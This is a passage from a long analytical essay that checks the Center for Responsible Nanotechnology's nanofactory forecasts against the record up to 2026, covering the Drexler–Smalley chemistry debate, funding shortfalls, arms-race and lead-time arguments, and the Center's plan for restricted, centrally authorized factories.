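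Phoenix's 2003 claim of "very little doubt" within three decades runs until 2033, so nobody can call it wrong yet, but the 23 years without a nanofactory are evidence against it. If "very little doubt" meant 95% and the chance of success was the same every year, that chance was about 9.5% a year, and the chance of reaching 2026 without a nanofactory was only about 10%. On the same assumptions, the chance of success in the remaining seven years is roughly even, well below the original 95%. However, Phoenix expected the work to become easier with time, which would shift more of the chance into the later years and make the lack of a nanofactory by 2026 less surprising.

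### Official forecasts and the claim of convergence

In 2008, Treder was encouraged because he saw mainstream scientific opinion moving steadily towards CRN's view. By his account, scientists had gone from "never" to "maybe by the end of the century", then to "not until at least 2050", and most recently to "perhaps around 2030 or so". He did not cite a survey or name any scientists.

The closest official counterpart to CRN's dates came from Mike Roco of the National Nanotechnology Initiative, who divided the field into four overlapping generations. Scientific American's *Nanotechnology's Future* gives the approximate time at which he expected industrial prototyping and early commercial use of each to begin:

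1. **Passive nanostructures, after 2000.** These are materials with fixed properties, such as the zinc oxide particles in sunscreen.
2. **Active nanostructures, from 2005.** They change during use, as a drug particle does if it releases its contents only at diseased tissue.
3. **Systems of nanostructures, from about 2010.** Many components work together, for example in three-dimensional circuits that partly assemble themselves.
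4. **Molecular nanosystems, after 2015–2020.** Single molecules and small groups of molecules act as separate devices in a network, as proteins do inside a cell.

The dates remained stable. Roco (2012), in *Nanotechnology Research Directions for Societal Needs in 2020*, still put the start of the fourth generation at about 2015–2020, but described the later generations as more uncertain. *The long view of nanotechnology development*, a ten-year review of the American program, has the same four generations in place by 2020.

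This can be read as official support for CRN. The Foresight Institute told its blog readers that the terminology in Roco's 2004 version would be new to them but the concepts would be familiar. In November 2006 Treder took the new official claims for "fourth generation nanotechnology" as a sign that mainstream rejection of CRN's view was fading.

But Roco and CRN were forecasting different things. Roco's fourth generation did not require a machine that copies itself or a tabletop machine that makes finished products. His 2012 examples, still at the research stage, included biomaterials for repairing nerves and molecules that assemble themselves into porous walls. Chemists could reach the fourth generation with self-assembling molecules and still be far from building a nanofactory.

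Scientists who commented on the nanofactory itself disagreed much more with CRN's dates. In September 2006 the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported several reactions to Treder's fifteen-year forecast, and Christine Peterson reproduced them on Foresight's blog. William Price of the University of Western Sydney thought desktop factories might be possible, but not within fifteen years. Chennupati Jagadish, whose research network had helped to sponsor the tour, guessed thirty or forty years (2036 to 2046), if at all. Ned Seeman, whose DNA device had been some of the best evidence for the polymer route, called the suggestion "wildly optimistic" and pointed out that most of the basic principles had not yet been demonstrated.

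Peterson still saw a trend in these answers because she remembered when the usual estimate had been "never", and later "centuries". She had a point, since a scientist who answers "not within fifteen years" is at least taking the question seriously. But that answer is far from agreement on 2030, and four people in one news story cannot show what a whole profession thought.

Treder concluded that "uncertainty is being removed", but that would not follow even if he was right about the trend. Two groups can converge on a wrong date, and CRN had just moved its own dates five years towards the sceptics' view. If most scientists really expected nanofactories around 2030, CRN had a reason to push its dates back further. The argument over feasibility had also not ended, though Treder thought it had. When Open Philanthropy later reviewed the field, it was highly uncertain how effective policy research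 could be without greater consensus on whether the technology was feasible.

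## Why molecular manufacturing had not arrived by 2026

There are three plausible reasons why CRN's dates passed without a nanofactory. The chemistry may not work as CRN's founders, Phoenix and Treder, imagined. Governments and companies may never have paid for a serious attempt. Or researchers may have found better uses for the same tools, such as building with DNA and designing proteins. All three could be true, but the first would mean that Phoenix and Treder misjudged the chemistry, while the second would mean that they misjudged what others would fund.

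### Smalley's objections and Drexler's replies

The best-known dispute about the chemistry was between Drexler and Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, which are cage-shaped carbon molecules. On 1 December 2003, the trade magazine Chemical & Engineering News published four letters between them, which Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*.

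Smalley had made two objections in Scientific American in 2001. He argued that an assembler would need many tiny fingers to control every atom around the site of a reaction, and that there would be no room for them all because the fingers would also be made of atoms (the "fat fingers" problem). He also argued that an atom would tend to bond to the finger holding it and stay attached (the "sticky fingers" problem).

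Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would position whole reactive molecules and let them react, as enzymes and ribosomes do. The atoms inside each molecule stay bonded to their neighbours during the reaction, so nothing else has to hold them.

Smalley accepted the comparison with enzymes but argued that it limited what an assembler could make. Enzymes, he wrote, work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and biology has never produced a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper, aluminium or titanium. An assembler that used enzymes therefore could not make a radio or a laser. If Drexler meant something that worked without water but was as selective as an enzyme, Smalley wrote, he was relying on a field of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and Smalley asked him to describe it.

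Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would bring each molecule into contact with only its intended partner, so most unwanted reactions could not start. He calculated that well-chosen reactions could run about a million times a second and be as reliable as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer would change the conditions or choose a different product.

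In his last letter, Smalley conceded that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but "most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He argued that the atoms have to move along a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and that a robot arm controls only a few of those dimensions. He had seen no convincing argument that more than "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

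Drexler won the argument about fingers, because Smalley was attacking a machine that Drexler had not designed. Smalley also overstated the need for water. The National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, later pointed out that the protein complex that produces oxygen in photosynthesis does not operate in a watery environment. But Smalley's objection that few reactions would work reliably was a good one, and Drexler could answer it only with calculations. They could not settle the question by letter, since chemists have to find out which reactions work by trying them.

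A few people tried to develop molecular manufacturing. Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a three-year computer study, finished in 2007, of 65 reaction sequences and nine tool tips. In simulation, these were enough to build diamond, graphene and the tool tips themselves, and the researchers also calculated the plausible side reactions. Laboratory experiments began in October 2008 with $3 million for five years, largely through a British research council's support for Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham. The Collaboration's website mentions work from 2025 but still presents the first controlled demonstration of building diamond this way as a goal, although much of its text dates from about 2010.

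By 2015 Moriarty thought molecular manufacturing would be feasible only with a limited range of materials. His opinion deserves weight because he had worked on the experiments. He was not quite rejecting Drexler, who also discussed only a limited range of materials.

### What the National Research Council concluded

Two days after the letters appeared, a new US law called for a study of whether "molecular self-assembly" could be used for manufacturing. In self-assembly, molecules drift at random until they settle into a stable arrangement, as water molecules do when water freezes. The National Research Council published the study in 2006 as *Molecular Self-Assembly*, a chapter of its report *A Matter of Size*. The council's committee, which had heard CRN's presentation in 2005, broadened the question to systems that build complicated things with molecular precision.

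It found that self-assembly already worked for materials and simple devices, but that errors would prevent it from building anything complicated. If each of N steps has a small probability e of going wrong, the chance that all N go right is (1 − e)ᴺ, which is close to exp(−Ne). In Phoenix's factory design, each of the smallest blocks contains up to 1.4 billion atoms, so an error rate of one in a million would leave about 1,400 mistakes in a block that size. For an even chance of a perfect block, the rate would have to be about one in two billion.

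The committee made this argument about simple self-assembly, which cannot correct mistakes. A machine that holds each molecule might be far more reliable, and a block might still work with a few atoms out of place. Drexler had claimed roughly the required reliability, but the committee's concern was that nobody had demonstrated it.

The committee identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, which used accepted science. But it concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions molecular factories could perform, or their error rates, speed and energy efficiency. It also concluded that nobody could say which line of research would lead to them. Modeling a structure on a computer can show that it would be stable without showing how to make it.

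CRN's forecasts depended on these numbers. Phoenix needed the speed of a fabricator to estimate how long a factory would take to copy itself, and the error rate to know whether it would copy itself at all. The committee's finding therefore undermined any confident date based on his engineering case, though it did not refute the case itself.

The committee compared Drexler's work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on rocket travel and to studies of space elevators. In his first letter to Smalley, Drexler had likened his studies to work on spaceflight before Sputnik. Tsiolkovsky was right, but Sputnik flew 54 years after his paper, and nobody has built a space elevator. Even when a theoretical analysis is sound, the machine it describes may take decades to build or may never be built.

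The committee did offer one rough timetable, for chipmaking. Chipmakers in 2006 made features 90 nanometres wide. If they kept halving that size every five years, they would reach atomic dimensions around 2046. The committee warned that many unpredictable factors would affect the outcome. Even so, this extrapolation from an industry with enormous budgets put mass production at atomic precision 26 years after CRN's "almost certainly" date for a nanofactory.

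The committee recommended funding investigators who could produce experiments, link them to the theoretical models and so guide the long-term vision. It suggested identifying the basic experimental steps on which the larger goal depended, and choosing demonstrations that would be useful in themselves. Following this sensible advice would have given CRN's readers something to check long before 2020.

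GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, published in June 2015, found that there was still no scientific consensus on whether molecular manufacturing was feasible, and no generally accepted proof or refutation. The experts GiveWell interviewed generally thought that some form of it was plausible in principle, and none suggested that the Smalley exchange had settled the matter. Britain's Royal Society had been dismissive, saying that it had seen no evidence for such machines in the peer-reviewed literature. But GiveWell noted that the Royal Society gave the subject only two pages and relied on the Smalley correspondence, a paper by Phoenix and Drexler, and the opinion of George Whitesides.

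The chemistry is therefore a possible but unconfirmed explanation. Failure to build a machine is strong evidence that it can't be built only if people have tried hard, and the spending figures suggest that they had not.

### How little anyone spent

The Nanofactory Collaboration's accounts are consistent with Phoenix's 2014 estimate of about $1 million a year for the whole field. The Collaboration valued the time and equipment its participants contributed at about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, or roughly $3.8 million over the decade. The Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, a non-profit devoted to the subject, had revenue of $2,194 in 2013.

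These sums are tiny beside what anyone thought the job would cost:

| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Phoenix, 2002: a government in a hurry | A few billion dollars over five to eight years |
| Phoenix, 2002: a company, once the necessary tools had matured | $100 million in under three years |
| Robert Freitas of the Nanofactory Collaboration | About $1 billion over 20 years |
| Richard Jones, a physicist at the University of Sheffield: enough to expand the field significantly | About $150 million over ten years |
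| Phoenix, 2014: actual spending | About $1 million a year |

The Foresight Institute reported Freitas's figure from an article in The Guardian, and Jones gave his to GiveWell. At $1 million a year, spending from 2003 to 2026 would total $23 million, less than a quarter of the figure for even the company project. The National Nanotechnology Initiative received more than $1.5 billion in the 2015 federal budget, about 1,500 times Phoenix's figure for molecular manufacturing. Some public money reached the field, including the British grant and the NASA grant for CRN's study, but none of it was on the scale of a development program.

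Phoenix partly blamed opposition from nanotechnology's leaders, among whom he counted the national program and the NanoBusiness Alliance, an industry group. He told GiveWell that, starting in the mid-1990s, this opposition and doubts that the technology was possible limited the careers of scientists who worked on molecular manufacturing.

There is independent evidence for this opposition. Baum reported that Smalley, a leading advocate of the national program, believed talk of dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. Smalley ended his last letter to Drexler by describing essays by Houston schoolchildren, nearly half of whom assumed self-copying nanobots were possible. He wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." The New Atlantis (2004) reported that Mark Modzelewski, who led the NanoBusiness Alliance, dismissed Drexler's ideas as "fantasies", but that lawmakers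 who voted for nanotechnology funding were thinking of Drexler's vision.

The evidence for career penalties is weaker, since GiveWell's notes of the conversation name no scientist who suffered one. Funding politics also cannot explain how the problem started, because it dates from the mid-1990s and the national program's leaders took charge of a program that began in 2000. Scientific doubt must have caused much of the early harm, and some of that doubt was reasonable, given how little anyone had demonstrated.

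American politics also doesn't explain why other countries stayed away. In 2002 Phoenix listed four governments that could afford a project: the United States, China, Japan and Europe (which he counted as one). He suspected that China might already want to try. None of the four is publicly known to have done so. They may all have been following the same scientific opinion, but a quarrel between Drexler and the leaders of an American funding program was hardly a reason for China to hold back. A secret project is possible, but one that began by 2005 and took the ten years Phoenix thought might be enough would have finished by 2015, and there has been no sign of its products.

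Drexler and Jones disagreed about whether more money would have helped. Drexler told GiveWell that progress had stalled because nobody agreed on whether the goal was feasible or how to reach it. Jones thought progress had been slow mainly because the science is hard, though he acknowledged that ambitious and uncertain projects have trouble finding support. He also argued that ordinary nanoscience was directly relevant to Drexler's designs. If he is right, the $1 million figure understates the relevant effort, because well-funded laboratories were studying how surfaces, molecules and heat behave at the nanoscale, though they did not intend to build a nanofactory.

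Funders wanted a demonstration before they would pay for a program, and researchers needed money to produce that demonstration. The Nanofactory Collaboration hoped that a first success with diamond would attract companies and governments, but the field had to rely on donated time to achieve it.

### What laboratories built instead

CRN's founders were right that the enabling technologies would improve. In his 2005 paper, Phoenix wrote that predicting how a protein folds was still difficult but that designing a sequence to fold into a chosen shape was becoming reliable. Researchers have since made great progress on both problems. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for computational protein design and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa won the 2016 prize for designing and making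 molecular machines, which are molecules with parts that move in a controlled way. In 2006, Paul Rothemund introduced DNA origami, in which short strands fold a long strand of DNA into a planned shape.

Researchers also got better at placing atoms with microscopes. By 2004, according to the National Research Council, Australian researchers had put single phosphorus atoms at chosen sites in a silicon crystal. They covered the silicon with hydrogen, removed selected hydrogen atoms with a microscope's very sharp tip, and used a chemical reaction to attach phosphorus at the exposed sites. Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney used this method to make a single-atom transistor in 2012, and in 2025 her company, Silicon Quantum Computing, reported an eleven-qubit quantum processor based on phosphorus atoms in silicon.

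CRN's three milestones (basic, exponential and integrated molecular manufacturing) give a way of measuring how far such results have come.

| Result | What it does | CRN milestone |
|---|---|---|
| Phosphorus atoms placed in silicon, to 2025 | Puts single atoms at chosen sites in a working device | Basic, but for one element in one kind of crystal |
| David Leigh's molecular machine, 2013 | Moves along a molecular track and joins amino acids in the order it meets them | Basic in part: chemists fix the order when they make the track |
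| Self-copying DNA rafts from New York University, 2017 | Serve as templates for copies, whose number grows exponentially | Short of exponential: chemists supply ready-made DNA tiles |
| Protein rotors from Baker's laboratory, 2022 | An axle and a ring, designed by computer, fit together and turn at random | None yet: a machine part without a motor |
| Nanofactory development pathway, 2025 | Describes experiments that might lead to a nanofactory | None: a plan |

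The first milestone has therefore been reached only in narrow forms, each with its own restricted set of materials. The DNA rafts come closest to CRN's second milestone, which required a tool that makes the parts of another tool and puts them together. A raft can arrange finished tiles into another raft, but it cannot make a tile. No laboratory is publicly known to have built a tool that does both, and nobody has come near the third milestone.

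The 2025 pathway comes from the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing, where Freitas works. The Nanofactory Collaboration describes it as the first known attempt to describe in full one experimental route that could lead directly to a working nanofactory. If that is correct, nobody had written down a full experimental route until at least five years after the date by which CRN had expected a nanofactory would almost certainly exist.

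DNA and protein design were a possible route to molecular manufacturing as well as rivals to it. Drexler had proposed in 2003 that engineers begin with self-assembled machines in solution and use them to build better ones. By 2015 he had in mind a device like a 3D printer, made of biological molecules and working in liquid, that would move in steps of about a nanometre. It would be only an early stage, because heat would shake it too much for it to place small molecules accurately. Jones, who also preferred to start with soft materials, doubted that anyone could get from them to the stiff machinery of a nanofactory. Phoenix himself warned in 2014 that the need for strong and conductive materials could especially delay exponential manufacturing.

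The researchers who improved these tools mostly had other goals, such as medicines, sensors and quantum computers. An advance could serve those goals without supplying the next part of a nanofactory. Drexler had predicted this problem in his second letter to Smalley, where he wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve molecular manufacturing. Phoenix was more optimistic in 2002, but the evidence to 2026 favors Drexler's forecast. Phoenix expected the ability to build nanoscale machines to emerge within a few decades as a side effect of other technologies, to the point where even a small team could make an assembler.

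### Whether the dates depended on a funded program

If CRN had said only that a nanofactory would follow within ten years of a large program, the lack of a program would excuse CRN. Phoenix came close to making such a conditional claim in July 2002, when he warned that the research could be years or even decades late if the wrong people believed assemblers were impossible.

But he decided that the doubters would not succeed in blocking the work. "Call me optimistic," he wrote. He expected military and commercial competition to make somebody pay for it, so his summary gave dates without qualification. The forecast therefore included a prediction about funding, and that prediction was wrong for the "likely" date of 2017.

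Treder qualified his forecasts even less. In January 2005 he attached a condition about the theory but none about funding, and in his 2008 review he attached no condition. A policymaker who read that the technology would "almost certainly" exist by 2020 had no reason to think the forecast depended on a multibillion-dollar program that nobody had started.

Lack of funding is a good explanation for why molecular manufacturing had not arrived by 2026, but it does little to defend CRN's dates. There is strong evidence that nobody paid for a serious attempt, so CRN was clearly wrong about how society would act. Its engineering claim remains untested, because little evidence exists about whether such an attempt would have succeeded.

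A nanofactory could exist by 2020 only if the chemistry worked, somebody funded a program early enough, and the program finished on time. To be 95% sure of all three, a forecaster would need to be about 98% sure of each, given the ones before it (0.983 × 0.983 × 0.983 ≈ 0.95). No one had grounds for that much confidence in any of them. With a generous 80% for each, the chance of all three is about 51%.

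By 2015 Phoenix had made his forecast conditional on substantial investment and agreement on how to proceed. He and Drexler suggested to GiveWell that, under those conditions, molecular manufacturing capable of changing society might be possible within a decade. The other three experts GiveWell interviewed expected it to take longer. Neither the investment nor the agreement had happened by 2025, so Phoenix and Drexler's forecast was not tested.

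## The Center's arms-race argument for preparing early

CRN wanted governments to start planning for nanofactories before anyone could build one, mainly because its founders feared an arms race. Phoenix made the case in 2003 in "Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning". He and Treder expanded it five years later in a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic (2008), *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection on threats to humanity as a whole. Put together, the two texts give an argument in five steps:

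1. A country with nanofactories could design weapons and multiply them very fast. An engineer could hold a prototype within hours of finishing the design, and the factories could build more factories.
2. Rivals could not judge each other's strength. New weapons would appear too quickly for spies to follow, and a small starter nanofactory would be easier to smuggle than a stick of gum.
3. Whoever got ahead would be tempted to attack before the others caught up.
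4. The fear of retaliation, which helped to keep the United States and the Soviet Union from nuclear war, might not prevent such an attack.
5. The last stages of development would go too quickly for governments to improvise, so controls must be ready beforehand.

Phoenix and Treder imagined, for example, an uncrewed aircraft carrying thousands of smaller ones, some lighter than a gram, which would scatter and seek targets together. They thought a briefcase full of weapons could plausibly kill much of an unprotected stadium crowd. But they knew of no published study of such weapons, and they expected software to take most of the development effort. New kinds of weapon would then appear only as fast as programmers could write and test the code. Factories could still copy a finished design quickly, so this limit weakens the claim about design more than the claim about numbers.

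Rapid growth creates the temptation to attack. If a lead of a few months could decide a war, every government would have a reason to disarm its rivals as soon as it got ahead. If every government accepted this reasoning, the first to build a nanofactory would know it was first, because otherwise another would already have attacked it. It could not be sure of keeping its lead for long, so it would have a reason to strike immediately. In 2003, Phoenix thought the likely result was either one power dominating the world and denying everyone else the technology, or a series of increasingly destructive wars.

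Phoenix and Treder doubted that nuclear deterrence was a good guide. The Cold War had only two main players, and nuclear programs are slow, expensive and fairly easy to track. Nanofactories would be cheap and easy to hide, so many countries could join the race and the balance of power could shift abruptly. The number of countries matters because one reckless government is enough to start a war. If, for illustration, each armed country had a 1% chance of starting one in any year, independently of the others, the yearly risk would be about 2% with two countries and 18% with twenty.

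They also expected war to do less harm to the country that started it. Robots could replace soldiers, nanofactories could quickly rebuild what the fighting destroyed, and countries that made everything at home would lose less by attacking a trading partner. In *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, an article for IEET, the think tank he later ran, Treder had pointed out that China relied on more than $40 billion a year of foreign investment, and he feared violent struggles there if money for its exports stopped flowing in. The trade argument is not very strong, since the European powers traded heavily with one another before 1914 and still went to war.

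Phoenix and Treder asked readers to examine the whole argument carefully. They warned that if it was plausible but wrong, it might provoke a needless first strike.

### Gubrud's earlier version

Much of this argument is older than CRN. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), Mark Gubrud, then at the University of Maryland, asked whether rival countries with molecular manufacturing could maintain an armed peace. He borrowed two ideas from Cold War strategy. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead brings a significant advantage, and a crisis is unstable if moving first brings one. He thought self-copying factories would make both unstable.

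If each side's factories double in number every d days, a side that starts t days earlier has 2^(t/d) times as many. With the daily doubling that CRN often assumed, a three-day lead means eight times as many factories. If the need to copy power and cooling equipment slows the doubling to three days, the same lead means only twice as many. Both sides would eventually run short of energy or materials, and the slower side could then catch up if it had similar resources. Because its advantage would be large but brief, the leader would be under pressure to use it.

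Gubrud worried most about a crisis at sea or in space, where the two sides' forces would mingle. Swarms of tiny sensors could find missile submarines, whose ability to hide had made the Cold War more stable. As both sides added machines, the distance between enemies and the time needed to destroy them would shrink. An attacker who struck everywhere at once could do enormous damage before the other side's machines could pass on a warning.

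Gubrud disagreed with CRN's founders on one important point, doubting that any country would gain a decisive lead. He argued that being early would be very expensive, so even a country that made a huge effort would be at most a few years ahead, and nuclear weapons would deter attack until the new machines were highly refined. Phoenix and Treder replied that this was unclear, since exponential growth and designs prepared in advance might make even a lead of a few months decisive.

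Gubrud's view is more convincing for the early years. Neither CRN text explains how a country with its first nanofactories would disarm a nuclear power, and in 2003 Phoenix claimed an overwhelming advantage only in conventional wars. But an arms race could start even if no country had a decisive lead. Gubrud thought the most compelling reason to expect a race was rivals' fear of such a lead. He also thought advanced artificial intelligence could create much the same danger without molecular manufacturing, by automating weapons production and war.

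### The other dangers, and why grey goo ranked below war

The 2003 article also covered dangers besides war. Phoenix expected criminals and terrorists to benefit from smaller and more capable tools. He thought cheap surveillance devices would let governments, criminals and neighbours invade privacy, and that tiny discarded products might harm health or the environment. Factories that copied themselves would reduce the value of both labour and capital. If companies or governments kept prices far above production costs, black markets would follow, as the entertainment industry was already finding with copied music and films. People denied cheap water filters or mosquito nets would have a strong reason to steal the technology, so very strict controls could make it harder to contain.

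CRN's ranking of grey goo, the scenario of runaway self-copying machines, became clearer during 2003. Its April report on eleven dangers described machines that could "eat the biosphere" unless somebody stopped them, according to KurzweilAI's *Dealing with future nanotech dangers* (2003). In "Start Planning", Phoenix rated them probably less dangerous than all-out war. By December, CRN was calling them more of a public issue than a scientific problem in its *Gray Goo Is A Small Issue* (2003).

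CRN had two main reasons to worry more about an arms race than about grey goo. First, Drexler's original fear of an accident assumed free-moving assemblers, but the fabricators in a nanofactory would do nothing if removed or unplugged. Second, CRN saw a stronger motive for building weapons than for building grey goo. In Kurzweil Library's *Worse Than Gray Goo* (2004), Phoenix argued that the weapons in an arms race would destroy much faster than grey goo and be easier to control, which would make their use easier to justify. Armies would pay for such weapons, while grey goo would appeal mainly to blackmailers, apocalyptic sects and irresponsible hobbyists.

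Phoenix and Treder still took deliberate release seriously in 2008, and thought cleaning up an outbreak might be impossible even with nanofactories. But they saw one advantage for the defenders. A cleaning robot would spend most of its time searching and would find targets faster where they were more common, so a fixed number of robots would destroy a roughly constant fraction of the machines each day. If the machines multiply at a daily rate r and the robots remove them at a daily rate c, a population of N changes by (r − c)N a day. The outbreak shrinks whenever c is greater than r, whatever its size, unless the machines are so dense that destroying them takes longer than finding them.

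### The lead-time argument

Phoenix ended his 2003 article by comparing two waiting times. Nanofactories might arrive in as little as ten years, and some kind of international administration would probably be necessary. Designing, funding and creating one, he wrote, "may require more than a decade". Let T be the number of years until the technology arrives and L the number of years needed to build the institutions. If work starts today, the institutions will be late whenever T is less than L. The lead-time argument is that governments should start now if:

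P(T < L) is not negligible

If "more than a decade" means twelve years, institutions that governments began building in 2003 would have been ready in 2015, two years after the earliest arrival Phoenix considered possible. A five-year delay in starting would have widened the gap to seven years.

The lead-time argument needs only a modest chance of early arrival. A sceptic in 2003 who gave the technology a 1% chance of arriving in any given year would have put the median arrival date at about 2072, and the chance of reaching 2026 without a nanofactory at about 79%. Yet that sceptic would also have had to accept a chance of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²) that it would arrive within twelve years. CRN could have made the argument without its "likely" and "almost certainly" dates, so their failure does not refute it.

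The 1% figure still needs justification. At 0.01% a year, the chance over twelve years is about 0.1%, and a government may reasonably have more urgent things to prepare for. CRN never gave a calculation that could settle the disagreement. In the 2008 chapter, Phoenix and Treder thought arrival before 2020 was technically plausible if a program of $100 million to $1 billion began around 2010. A reader who gave such a program a 20% chance of starting, and a 30% chance of succeeding in time if it did, would have put the probability of arrival before 2020 at 6%.

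Phoenix's estimates suggest that a government would be too late if it waited to prepare until someone started a large program. In 2003 he thought that a successful program might need several years and the institutions more than a decade. In 2014 he told GiveWell that a secret program might take as few as ten years, still slightly less than his estimate for the institutions, and might give no warning. It would need physicists and chemists, but not necessarily the best-known ones, so outsiders might not notice that they had stopped publishing.

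Waiting could also make L longer. Phoenix thought a country with an established program would be less willing to join an international one. Gubrud expected controls to be much easier to set up in peacetime than during a confrontation, though he acknowledged that people are least interested in arms control when they are least afraid of war.

### Whether early plans would fit, and what they cost

A high enough chance of early arrival does not by itself justify preparing now. The plans must also suit the technology that eventually arrives, and the work must cost less than it is likely to save. A fuller version of the condition is:

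p × f × B > C

Here p is the chance that the technology arrives before institutions would be ready if governments waited, f is the chance that plans made now would fit and work, B is the harm they would then prevent, and C is the extra cost of starting now. On the estimates of the sceptic above, if governments wait five years, p is the chance of arrival within seventeen years, or about 16%. If f is 20%, starting now is worthwhile only if it costs less than about 3% of the harm it could prevent. A small study of how to avoid a major war would cost far less than that.

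The field's history is a reason to keep f low. A government that had followed Drexler's 1986 warning would have prepared for escaping assemblers, a design that he and Phoenix later considered obsolete. Rules against free-moving replicators would have done little to control a nanofactory making drones. In 2014, eleven years after "Start Planning", GiveWell's notes of its interview with Phoenix still described great uncertainty about what people would build, how the military would use it and which interventions would help. Even whether the military effects would be harmful was in dispute. *Evaluating Future Nanotechnology* (Umbrello and Baum, 2018) cautioned that the technology might not be feasible but counted some of its possible military effects as positive.

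Some early measures would be useful even if nobody ever built a nanofactory. In 1997, Gubrud's first recommendation, apart from continued nuclear disarmament, was a treaty banning weapons in orbit and ground-based attacks on objects in space. Such a treaty could reduce the risk of war.

The lead-time argument is much stronger for an expert study than for an international development program. CRN ran on small grants and donations, and any large government could easily have afforded a study. A development program might have cost billions, and it could have brought forward the technology it was meant to control.

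Warnings can themselves do harm. The Foresight Institute's *Safety, Accidents, and Abuse* says that public concern for long-term problems is limited and should not be wasted on illusory ones. Phoenix and Treder themselves identified a more serious risk. Telling governments that the first to build a nanofactory could win everything might persuade one of them to start a program, or to attack a rival that already had one. CRN could have reduced this risk by stressing how uncertain a decisive lead was, but the 2003 article said that no country could risk letting a competitor control the technology.

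### Whether defences could keep up

Robert Freitas, of the Nanofactory Collaboration, agreed with CRN that stopping the research would be a mistake, but he put more trust in defensive technology. Freitas (2006) argued in *Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?* that a ban would not stop everyone and would mainly delay the responsible groups who might build defences. He wanted to outlaw only the most dangerous systems, such as self-copying machines that can function in the wild, and to encourage responsible groups while slowing "nations of concern".

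His case is strongest against grey goo, since he had concluded in 2000 that effective countermeasures should be feasible with significant effort. It is weaker against an arms race. Putting responsible countries ahead gives their rivals the fear that Gubrud described, and governments would not agree on which countries were responsible. A defence against replicators also does not show that anyone could stop millions of small armed aircraft.

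In 2008 Phoenix and Treder called the balance between attack and defence one of the biggest unanswered questions. If defence proved fairly easy, many armed states might coexist, even with some unreliable ones among them. They suggested a research organization that would develop defences and give its results to everyone, to avoid favouring one side. Work on defences can also reveal ways to attack, however. By 2014 Phoenix thought attack would be much easier, because of the scale, number and variety of possible weapons. GiveWell's notes include no calculation to support this view.

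### Phoenix's change of mind in 2014

CRN's April 2003 report favoured an "early, closely guarded, international development program" as the approach likely to keep the most control in the long run. In KurzweilAI's *Revolution in a Box*, CRN said people should develop the technology as fast as they could do so safely and responsibly, because the only realistic alternative was irresponsible development.

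GiveWell recorded that by 2014 Phoenix had reversed his position and preferred gradual, public work by hobbyists and academics to a secret government project. He had previously wanted a single, guarded program, though he had not recommended a secret national one, and he now wanted a loose community whose members might compete. Such work would be slower, would be less likely to give one country a dangerous lead, and would have no military component.

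He suggested that a donor first ask a group of experts to check his analysis. They would consider whether a secret project was likely to lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for open development. If they favoured open development, the donor could pay a few scientists to design cheap tools and projects for hobby groups, probably starting with self-assembling DNA. His model was RepRap, a project begun in 2005 to build a 3D printer that could print its own plastic parts.

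The change fits the lead-time argument well, because slower development makes T longer and gives institutions more time, but it fits less well with the 2008 chapter. In that chapter, Phoenix and Treder argued that without adequate defences, as few groups as possible should have the most destructive weapons, and they listed irresponsible hobbyists among those who might release grey goo. Phoenix was now more willing to accept that risk to avoid a race between states. He took some comfort from biotechnology, where many dangerous uses had not been pursued.

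Open work might not prevent a secret project. A government could use the published results and complete the last steps in private, at lower cost than if it had started alone. Phoenix did not expect the hobbyists to produce a nanofactory soon, so a government might still build one first.

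## The Center's plan for restricted factories and global administration

CRN's founders wanted to put a nanofactory in almost every home without letting anyone use it to build weapons or an unrestricted factory. In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology*, Phoenix and Treder (2003) explained in January how this might work, and they revised the plan that December. The plan required a factory with built-in limits and an authority to decide what the factory could make.

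Phoenix and Treder were answering an early version of the argument that Reynolds, a law professor at the University of Tennessee, later made in *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (2003) in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology. Reynolds had arranged the possible policies on a single scale from a complete ban to no restrictions. Phoenix and Treder thought governments should control factories and products separately. Ordinary safety rules would be enough for most products, because a car built by a nanofactory, like any other car, can't copy itself. The factory is far more dangerous because it could build weapons or more factories. But if it could build only approved products, almost anyone could safely own one.

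### The restricted factory

All instructions to the fabricators would enter the factory through one interface, where engineers could place the restrictions.

The simplest restriction would be a permanent, built-in list of safe designs. Phoenix and Treder thought this fairly reliable but not very useful, and feared that somebody might open the factory and reprogram the list. They preferred to connect every factory to a central library. The factory would need authorization from the library before each job and would report its status to it.

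Each design would carry a cryptographic signature, a number that the library computes from the design with a secret key. The factory would build only designs with a valid signature. It could check a signature but could not produce one, and any change to the design would make the check fail.

The connection could also be continuous, and a factory that lost it would permanently disable itself. The connection would reveal tampering as it happened, and the police could arrest whoever was responsible. If engineers found a security flaw in one model, the library could shut down every factory of that model. A physical cable would also show where each factory was, so the library could apply local laws.

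Product designers would combine ready-made blocks rather than work with single atoms. Each block would be about 1,000 atoms wide and contain about a billion atoms, making it several times smaller than a bacterium. A block might contain a motor or a computer, but none would contain machinery for assembling molecules, and the blocks would be too big to assemble molecules themselves. Phoenix and Treder concluded that people could combine the blocks freely without creating a new kind of nanofactory. They thought children could use the simplest design kits, which they compared to Lego's robotics sets.

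### From a design to a finished product

A powered wheelchair would go through roughly these steps:

1. An engineer designs the wheelchair from standard blocks. The design program will not let her use anything smaller.
2. Software checks how much energy and computing power the design contains and whether it is strong enough.
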